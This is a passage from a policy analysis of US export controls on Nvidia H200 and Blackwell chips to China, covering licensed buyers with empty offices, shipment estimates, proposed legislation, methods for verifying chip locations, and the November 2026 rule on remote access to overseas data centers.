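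The Times had reported in September that Maginfra, another company BIS approved to handle H200s, had an office that appeared unused. Analysts link it to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Both companies appear on several of Nvidia's applications, along with a third, Aivres Systems. The House committee calls such firms possible smuggling fronts, but its evidence is public reporting about the risk of diversion. Neither the committee nor the Times has shown that New Matrix or Maginfra diverted a chip.

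A visit to each registered address would have shown that both offices were empty. BIS calls such a visit a pre-license check, one of the most routine steps in export control. BIS officials need China's cooperation for a formal visit, but anyone can read a building directory or telephone the management office without it. Nvidia could also have sent an employee to the offices before naming the companies on its applications.

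An empty registered office does not prove that a company is a sham, since new firms often register at one address and work at another. But a company that assembles servers needs a workshop with staff, equipment and electricity. BIS could have asked New Matrix where it planned to do the work and then sent someone to look. Searching the corporate records, as the Times did, would have revealed the owners' connections to Wise Road. Those connections were a good reason to ask more questions, although they would not automatically have barred New Matrix, which was not itself on the Entity List.

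BIS could have afforded these checks. Only 21 applications had been approved by May, and about two dozen firms by November. At $25,000 a chip, the approved chips were worth about $22 billion, an average of about $1 billion per application. Even if a thorough visit and ownership search cost $50,000 per firm, checking every firm would have cost about $1.2 million.

BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. These measures may deter violations, but they don't explain how New Matrix passed the review. BIS may have known about the empty office and had other evidence that the company was real. If so, it didn't tell the newspaper what that evidence was.

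Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that China's military would have no good reason to rely on American chips and that Beijing tightly restricts H200 imports. Import limits reduce how many chips a suspicious company can get, but neither point addresses whether Nvidia had checked that New Matrix had premises. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the necessary due diligence.

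The investigation also identified two approved companies with ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang. An office visit would not have revealed those ties, so good screening needs both an address check and an ownership check. A sensible rule would require both checks for every company that handles the chips, including assemblers.

### How many chips arrived

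A license allows a sale but does not require it. BIS marked the approved licenses in the released records "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records end in May, so they do not show whether the chips shipped later.

Little had changed two months later. On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was describing exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). BIS was meanwhile licensing more buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026), so a lack of American licenses did not explain the low deliveries.

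Nvidia's accounts support Kessler. AiSeek puts H200 shipments to Chinese customers at less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia reported total revenue of $96.2 billion for that quarter, so those shipments were worth less than $1 billion and possibly far less. In its forecast for the next quarter, the company assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

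That forecast proved too low. Deliveries began in August, and licensed sales to China that quarter came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) puts total revenue at $115.8 billion. In November Nvidia again left licensed sales to China out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That alone would be weak evidence that sales are over, since Nvidia had left them out of the earlier forecast too and then made them. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence.

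Neither Nvidia nor BIS has published the number of chips delivered. The estimate of 96,000 chips sold in the quarter assumes a price of $25,000 each. It would be 80,000 at $30,000 each, or 120,000 at $20,000. The table shows this estimate alongside the other stages. Some chips are counted at more than one stage, and those waiting in Hong Kong may include some that Nvidia has sold.

| Stage | Chips | Share of chips requested |
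|---|---|---|
| Requested by May 2026 | 3,444,160 | 100% |
| Approved by May 2026 | 879,868 | 26% |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | 17% |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | About 96,000 | 3% |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two people who spoke to Reuters. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, although Chinese technology companies want the chips. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips and record the sales later, which would explain why Nvidia's sales are modest despite such a large stockpile.

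Customs receipts could test the figure. If all 600,000 chips had passed through the United States at $25,000 each, importers would have paid about $3.75 billion in duty. Much lower receipts would suggest that the stockpile is smaller than the sources believe, or that some chips did not take the legal route.

Most of the stockpile is probably idle because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 H200s would need roughly 750 megawatts before cooling.

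For now, Beijing is limiting China's supply of H200s more tightly than Washington is. Beijing's import permits are therefore a better guide than the January rule to how many H200s China will have next year.

Beijing could also quickly change its mind and admit the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips already count as exported. If Beijing issued the permits, they could go to the companies named on existing licenses without a new decision by BIS. BIS could revoke the licenses first, which would make further transfers illegal, but it would struggle to stop trucks from carrying the chips to the mainland.

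### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

BIS told Congress who the approved buyers were, and the public found out six months after the May summary because Mast chose to release it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like foreign arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress of a proposed license and wait 30 days, during which Congress could try to block it. The bill would also make it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centers in friendlier countries.

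Congress's power to block a license would probably matter less than it sounds. The Constitution requires such a resolution to go to the president, who can veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales and has never used it to stop one.

The advance notice could be more useful. Committee staff would have 30 days to look up a company such as New Matrix, and BIS would know that outsiders were going to check its work. If Congress published the names, journalists and rival companies could check them too. Exporters would object that this reveals their customers and prices to competitors, which is the main reason license applications are confidential. Congress could address much of that objection by publishing buyers' names and quantities but not prices.

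However, notice would not help after delivery, because the bill's review takes place before BIS issues a license. It would also add a month to every sale, even to buyers who raise no concerns. With 21 applications approved in about five months, Congress could manage the extra work, but delays might give Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei.

Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026 with broad support from both parties, but it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

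## Checking where the chips are after sale

The January 2026 rule lets BIS license H200s for a Chinese data center without requiring anyone to show a year later that the chips are still there. The same gap exists for sales in Southeast Asia, which most known smuggling routes run through. Closing it in either case requires locating chips after the seller has given up control of them.

Checking on a chip licensed for sale to China requires a more precise location than checking on one sold elsewhere. When a Malaysian company buys a server, BIS mainly wants to know that it has not gone to China, so a rough location is enough. A licensed H200 is already in China. If its buyer passed it to a military laboratory across town, the chip might move only a few kilometers, so a check has to place it in a particular building. Some of the cheapest methods are precise enough for the Malaysian server but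 not for the licensed H200.

### Six methods compared

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways of verifying a chip's location that they think could be in use within about a year. BIS could do most of this work itself, require exporters to do it, or hand it to outside auditors, though it has no system yet for accrediting them. The table's last column summarizes the weaknesses they discuss.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Maturity | Main weakness |
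|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established | Staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established | Faked video |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established | Faked video |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel | Swapped serial numbers |
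| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Novel | Relayed signals, chips that are offline |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, not test results. They considered three kinds of evader: well-funded organizations with state ties, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers who exist to supply barred customers. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated evader has ways around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one can defeat a "low" method alone. The researchers also judged costs informally, weighing money, the burden on companies and the complexity for BIS.

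The "high" ratings are therefore not detection rates, and two of the three look generous. On-site inspection is rated "high", but the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used replicas to fool inspectors. Delay-based verification is also rated "high", though Avellar and Grunewald list several ways a capable opponent could make it give wrong results.

### Tracing documents

To trace documents, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and follows the paperwork for each one. The auditor first checks that the license, purchase order, invoice, export filing and end-user statement agree on the parties, quantity and destination. The auditor then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Certifiers of sustainable commodities use much the same method to follow goods from one owner to the next.

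Document checks are probably the cheapest method per shipment, because nobody has to travel and a language model can do much of the reading. But a company can forge papers, as the defendants in both the Super Micro and Earthmade cases allegedly did. Genuine papers can also be out of date, since a warehouse receipt shows that a chip arrived but not whether it is still there.

Following every chip through resellers in several countries would not be feasible, so Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers. The shipping records may matter more for inspections, because an inspector who visits a data center needs a list of the serial numbers that should be there, and compiling that list starts with those records.

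### Inspecting the site

Before an inspection, the company sends the license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of its server racks, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will receive the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors choose a sample of chips and check their serial numbers against the inventory. They take photographs marked with the time and location, and report any discrepancy. BIS can use the report when the company applies for another license.

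Inspectors also have to check that people and machines are what they appear to be. One Super Micro defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing visitors' and hosts' credentials with the names sent in advance, testing whether servers work, and looking for signs that someone has moved a label. A stronger test is to turn a chip on and have it sign a message with its built-in cryptographic key, which a replica lacks. That takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors might use it on only some chips.

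A site visit can expose a violation even without a good inventory. An inspector who knows roughly how many servers a company bought can see whether the building is big enough to hold them.

How many chips should inspectors check? If they choose at random from a large site:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Suppose a data center should have 10,000 chips but 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. Each random check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that 60 checks all do is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. Checking 60 chips therefore reveals at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 100 chips, or 1%, are missing, 60 checks reveal a missing chip about 45% of the time, and it would take about 300 checks to get back to 95%.

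This result depends on three assumptions:

- The records are true. If the company reported only 9,500 deliveries, the 500 chips it sent elsewhere would not be on the list, and no sample drawn from that list could find them missing.
- The chips are real. If replicas stand in for the 500 missing chips and inspectors recognize only half of the replicas they see, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%.
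- The inspectors choose freely. If the company steers them to racks that it knows are complete, they will find nothing however many chips they check.

The sample also has to be spread across many servers. Eight chips usually share a server, and a smuggler takes the whole server, so checking all 64 chips in eight servers reveals much less than checking one chip in each of 60 servers.

BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. It reported more than 1,500 worldwide in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. It then had roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some involved AI chips.

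BIS probably has enough staff to inspect the licensed buyers in China. Visiting each of the two dozen or so approved firms twice a year would take about 50 checks, or 3% of the 2023 total. Getting access is harder, because American officials can inspect a Chinese company only with the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along.

For years, BIS complained that the ministry delayed these visits. In October 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's head of export enforcement, announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin putting the company on its Unverified List. Being listed means extra paperwork and fewer exemptions for anyone selling to the company. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. The ministry then allowed a round of visits, and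 that December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

The deadline gave China a reason to admit inspectors, but no reason to admit them without warning. Sixty days gives a buyer plenty of time to borrow servers from another site or build replicas. BIS has more leverage over an H200 buyer than over most Chinese companies because it can make short-notice visits a condition of the license and refuse the next application if the ministry blocks a visit. That leverage lasts only while the buyer wants more American chips and Beijing is willing to let the chips in.

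### Watching by video

An auditor could check on the chips without traveling to the data center by watching a feed from fixed cameras installed there. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material this way, with cameras in housings that show whether anyone has opened them. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands.

The other option is a live walkthrough. An employee carries a camera through the data center while the auditor tells them which aisle to walk down, which rack to open, and which serial number to show. The auditor can also ask the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just made up, which rules out a recording. This suits sites where fixed cameras aren't practical or where another check has found something odd.

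Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so neither method is safe against a determined operator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defenses. The auditor should control an encrypted link to the camera, and each camera should hold a digital certificate that proves which device is filming. Fixed cameras should film one another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by another. Laser scanners could detect movement around the racks, which would force a forger to fake two kinds of data at once.

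All of these defenses protect the video, but a working camera could still be filming a rack of replicas. Cameras also don't cover any building the company has not declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where a system built around visits to known facilities failed to detect a secret weapons program. Video is most useful between physical inspections, to show that equipment the inspectors have already tested is still in place.

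### Asking for a chip back

BIS could require owners to send in chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors to the chips. It would choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would inspect it, compare it with the records and send it back. The short deadline makes it hard to bring the chip in from another country first, and BIS could require a well-known courier so that the owner cannot disguise where the package was sent from.

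Under this method, the owner can't choose which chips inspectors see, because BIS picks the serial numbers and the owner must produce those chips. If 5% of the chips on the list are gone, 60 random requests will turn up at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

Owners already have to remove chips that break. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, operators physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so 100 return requests would add less than a quarter to that work. BIS could also lend a spare chip while the original is away.

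Those same failures give a dishonest owner an excuse. A company that has sold 200 chips to a smuggler can say they broke and were scrapped. BIS would therefore need owners to report failed chips as they remove them, and preferably to return the failed chips too.

The method also requires a central register of who owns each chip, which BIS does not have. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a chip bearing another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

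Returns would be less informative in China. A laboratory in Beijing could deliver a chip to the American embassy as quickly as the approved buyer could, so a successful return would show only that the chip was somewhere near Beijing and that the buyer could still get hold of it. This would rule out a permanent sale to an unknown party, but the buyer could still have lent the chip to someone else.

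### Timing the chip's answer

Delay-based location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message containing a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took. Since light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond:

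maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers within 1 millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometers. It is probably much closer, because indirect cable routes, delays at routers and the time the chip needs to sign all make it look farther away than it is. Making a chip look nearer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an evader could shorten response times with private fiber and fast connections.

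This is precise enough for many of the sales that worry BIS. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometers from Hong Kong, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. If a chip answers in 10 milliseconds, and nobody has stolen its key or tampered with the landmark, it is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark and cannot be in China. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border.

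A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be in China or in Malaysia behind a congested network. An operator can also add delay on purpose to hide the chip's location. The method therefore works only if owners must prove that their chips are in an allowed place and face an inspection when they fail to.

The landmark also has to allow for ordinary variation in response times. Suppose chips that have not been moved respond in 4 to 9 milliseconds. A verifier who wants to accept nearly all of them will set the limit at 9 milliseconds. A smuggler with a fast private fiber line could then relay the messages to a chip farther away, as long as the extra trip takes no more than 5 milliseconds. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of slack can hide about 100 kilometers of fiber, so 5 milliseconds could hide about 500 kilometers. That is enough to reach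 China from Hanoi, though not from Kuala Lumpur.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of a chip's private key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could defeat the check by putting it in another machine next to the landmark. That machine could then answer quickly on behalf of a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method against each other. An opponent who took over a landmark server could also fake the measurements without touching a chip.

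The cost of checking chips' locations is too small to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software inside the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. Nvidia took in about $12.5 million every 15 minutes in the quarter to October 2026. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

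The more serious limit is that chips respond only when they are on and connected, so the method can't track them while smugglers are trucking or warehousing them. It would also give no information about the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Once a licensed chip is running in China, locating it to within 100 kilometers doesn't distinguish Tencent's data center from others in the same city. Delay-based checks could show that the chip hasn't left the region, but establishing whose building it is in requires an inspection.

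### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a system partly based on this principle. *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (Converge Digest, 2026) describes the system, which became generally available in May, as a free service that lets data center operators monitor the health and integrity of their GPUs. The operator installs a program, known as an agent, that sends data from the servers to Nvidia, and this data can also help show whether chips have gone missing. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines this data with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations.

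Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service was optional at first. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use it if they are outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The penalty for refusing seems to be commercial, since *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) had already reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

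Fleet Intelligence would be most useful for detecting the kind of discrepancy found at Megaspeed. If fewer GPUs send data than a cloud company bought, Nvidia can see the gap without sending anyone to count, and much sooner than it could through occasional visits. Replica servers would not hide the gap, because they send no data.

But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator, who installs the agent, can also disable or remove it. The chip then keeps computing but stops reporting, and Nvidia has to work out whether it broke, lost its connection, went into storage or left the country. It is normal for a few chips at a large site to stop reporting, but several thousand would need an explanation that the agent can't provide.

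The requirement also misses many of the companies in the smuggling cases. A front company that buys servers through a reseller has no Nvidia partnership to lose and will not install the agent. Big Chinese internet companies such as Tencent and Alibaba are not neoclouds in the usual sense, so the requirement may not apply to the H200s that BIS has licensed. BIS could cover those chips by making reports from them a license condition, if the buyers and Beijing agreed.

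### Chips that stop working without permission

Some researchers want chips to do more than report. In the 5G CATS proposal of November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University would build a 5G radio into the same package as the GPU, along with a lock that can stop it from computing. Each approved data center would have a private 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier instead of the chip's owner. The check would work as follows:

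1. A verifier, such as a regulator, sends the chip a random number through the cell at an unpredictable time.
2. The chip signs a reply that includes the identity of the cell it is using.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the round-trip time, and compares the cell's identity with the carrier's own records.
4. If everything matches, the verifier sends a short-lived permission to compute, called a lease. If not, it sends nothing, and the chip stops when its current lease runs out.

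A chip therefore stops working if it stays offline or its radio is cut off, until it passes a later check. An earlier proposal, PowerCATS, measured delays over the electricity supply and erased the chip's key after a failure, so the chip could not restart. That is too harsh when chips that are where they should be sometimes fail the check. The 5G design sets its time limit so that about one in a thousand answers from a correctly located chip arrives too late, and it flags a chip only after nine failures in a thousand rounds. If these failures are independent, a correctly located chip would be flagged by chance in about one in a million such runs.

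A built-in radio keeps the messages away from the operator's own software and network, which cause much of the variation in ordinary delay checks. Reply times over standard 5G still varied by about 39 milliseconds in simulation, enough to hide nearly 4,000 kilometers of fiber. With a version of 5G designed for short, predictable delays, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply that came through a 300-kilometer relay.

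Those results come from a simulation of a single chip on an otherwise idle cell. A real site might have thousands of chips sharing the cell, and the researchers have not yet simulated the comparison with the carrier's records. The design also needs new hardware, so it can't be used on H200s or any other chip already in use. In China it would also have a political problem, because Washington would be relying on records kept by the main mobile carriers, which are state-owned.

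| System | Status | What it could detect | If a chip stays offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use; compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | Chips that stop reporting or report from the wrong place | It keeps working, and Nvidia must find out why it is silent |
| Delay checks for BIS | Proposed | Chips that cannot prove they are near an approved place | It keeps working, and BIS may send an inspector |
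| 5G CATS | Proposed and simulated | Chips away from an approved site's 5G cell | It stops when its lease expires |
| PowerCATS | Proposed | Chips that fail a timing check over the power line | It cannot start up again |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters use some method of this kind. Representative Bill Huizenga and other lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Rules Committee (2026) received a version in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version would give the department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, reexported, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must be able to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern."

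The March text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) defines a mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, signed statements from companies and location signals from the chip itself as the three main possibilities. The Commerce Department would choose among them. It could require delay-based checks on every chip, or it might accept statements from the buyers, which would add little to the certifications BIS already collects.

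Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, rightly points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. The department could fix this by requiring audits at short notice in its regulations. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, although they are upper limits and the department can move faster.

The wording is also better suited to catching smuggled chips than to tracking licensed ones. The mechanism has to show whether a chip was diverted to a destination of concern, which presumably includes China. But an H200 that BIS has licensed for China is there legally, so checking which country it is in would not reveal that its buyer had handed it to a barred user. To detect that, the department would have to require a check of the exact site.

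The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), in a vote that Avellar and Grunewald note was unanimous. Brian Mast, the chairman, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they won't reach China's military. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would lead to about $12 million of federal spending from 2026 to 2031. If a thorough site visit costs $50,000, $12 million would pay for 240 visits over the whole period, so the estimate makes sense only if companies do most of the checking.

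The bill's prospects improved sharply in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. Five days later, on December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and McGuire told the reporters it would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

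As of December 8, the bill was not yet law, though the House could vote within days. Supporters of the chip measures wanted them in the defense bill because Congress passes one nearly every year. If the president signs the bill around the end of the year and the one-year deadline from June is still in the text, the tracking requirement would take effect by about the end of 2027. It would not apply to chips already abroad unless their owners lawfully reexported or transferred them, which smugglers would not do.

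### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Still, Nvidia's decision to judge the locations of more than 100,000 GPUs by communication delay is good evidence that the basic method is feasible. It is weaker evidence that the method would hold up against a well-funded opponent, which remains untested.

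Another objection is that tracking would make chips less secure. Any new channel into a chip gives hackers something to attack, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a spy or a saboteur. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number does not need to reveal what it is computing, and Scher and Thiergart note that such a system could disclose just the chip's general location. The risk is far greater if chips need permission to run, because anyone who took control of the 5G verifier or knocked it offline could halt every data center that depended on it. Lawmakers can require location checks without accepting that risk, because measuring delay does not require the power to switch a chip off.

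Some customers may also dislike being monitored, whatever the design. A cloud company in Malaysia might worry that Nvidia, or the US government through Nvidia, will learn how many chips it has and how heavily it uses them, and buy from a Chinese supplier instead. But Nvidia has far more to lose from driving customers away than Congress does, and it has imposed monitoring on foreign cloud companies anyway, so it presumably expects most of them to stay. Honest customers may even benefit from monitoring if the alternative is a license requirement for their whole country, like the one BIS imposed on Malaysia in November. BIS could give them more reason to accept it by approving monitored buyers faster.

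Beijing's objection is harder to answer. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged tracking functions and backdoors in the H20, long before Congress came close to requiring any. When lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the defense bill, Beijing denounced the chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious, because an American law would require foreign-owned chips to reveal their location to an American company or agency, and some American researchers are openly designing chips that a regulator could stop.

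Nvidia could let Chinese experts examine the location software, which might show that it has no hidden functions. That would not help if Beijing doesn't want Washington to know where Chinese companies' chips are. Beijing can keep tracked chips out by refusing import permits, as it has already done with most H200s.

Agreed inspections are therefore the more promising condition for licensed sales to China. They require no new software on the chips, China's Ministry of Commerce can watch everything the inspectors do, and they can confirm that a chip is in a particular building. Washington would have to secure the right to inspect at short notice and to choose freely which chips to test. Beijing has no obvious reason to grant either unless the license depends on it.

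## Checking who uses the chips, including over the network

A data center in Malaysia can pass every location check while its chips train a model for a company in Beijing. The company's engineers send their program and training data over the internet, the chips run for weeks, and the engineers download the finished weights. An approved cloud company inside China could also rent licensed H200s to a barred laboratory without moving them. Controlling remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them, requires checking who the customers are and what they are doing.

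### Renting abroad before November 2026

For years, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not import. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The chip controls that began in 2022 covered shipments and left this position in place.

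Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated this in guidance on May 31. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains that the requirement stayed in force after BIS decided a year earlier not to enforce parts of a Biden-era rule. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore needed a license to put its own B200s in a Malaysian data center but generally did not need one to rent them from a Malaysian company.

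Journalists have described two large rentals of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One involves Datasection, a Japanese cloud company with about 15,000 of them in data centers in Japan and Australia. According to Wccftech, it won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one customer, which people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times was Tencent. Asked whether Tencent was the client, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," Asianet Newsable reports. The arrangement did not violate the rules then in force, according to an incident database entry, OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

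In the other, larger deal, ByteDance planned to use about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Each system holds 72 B200 chips, for a total of about 36,000. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* values the deal at $2.5 billion. Nvidia said the deal was legal, and BIS was reportedly "on board," according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

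Those 36,000 chips have about the computing power of 90,000 H100s. ByteDance had received roughly 10,000 H200s in China by August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). One rental would give ByteDance about nine times as much computing power as its first licensed purchases, on chips that the US government would not let it buy.

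There is no good public total for such rentals, but the data centers being built in Malaysia could house many more. In early 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) counted about 3 gigawatts of capacity under construction there. At about 120 kilowatts per system, ByteDance's cluster would need 60 megawatts, or 2% of that. American cloud companies are also building in Malaysia, so the 3 gigawatts isn't a measure of Chinese demand.

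The Tencent and ByteDance deals both appear to have been lawful when the companies made them. But the November 2026 rule includes assertions about the legality of earlier data centers with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable." The dispute could depend on the wording of the 2023 requirement, which covers chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. BIS might argue that chips bought for a data center built around one Chinese tenant were "for" that tenant, though this would be an awkward argument to make about a deal that BIS knew of and did not oppose.

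### What the November 2026 rule requires

The November 19 rule contains two separate license requirements, one based on the data center's customers and the other on its country.

The customer requirement applies worldwide. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, which is the TPP of all the chips those companies can use, added together:

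12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200s

With B200s, which are about 2.5 times as powerful, the limit is roughly 300 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster would be about 120 times that limit.

A provider can't avoid the limit just by spreading the chips across several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers," which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. Three linked sites with 500 H200s each for Chinese customers would need a license. Indirect access also counts, such as when a Chinese company rents through a middleman.

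The requirement can also apply after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H200s to serve local banks and later wants to rent them to Tencent. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a license for the new use. It will review applications case by case, so large rentals to Chinese companies remain possible.

The country requirement covers advanced chips going to the five countries that BIS considers at higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia, regardless of who will use the chips. Exporters must file monthly reports to use the exemption for American-headquartered companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption doesn't apply to the customer requirement, so an American cloud company would still need a license to fill a Malaysian data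 center with chips for ByteDance.

| Destination of the chips | License needed before November 19, 2026? | License needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
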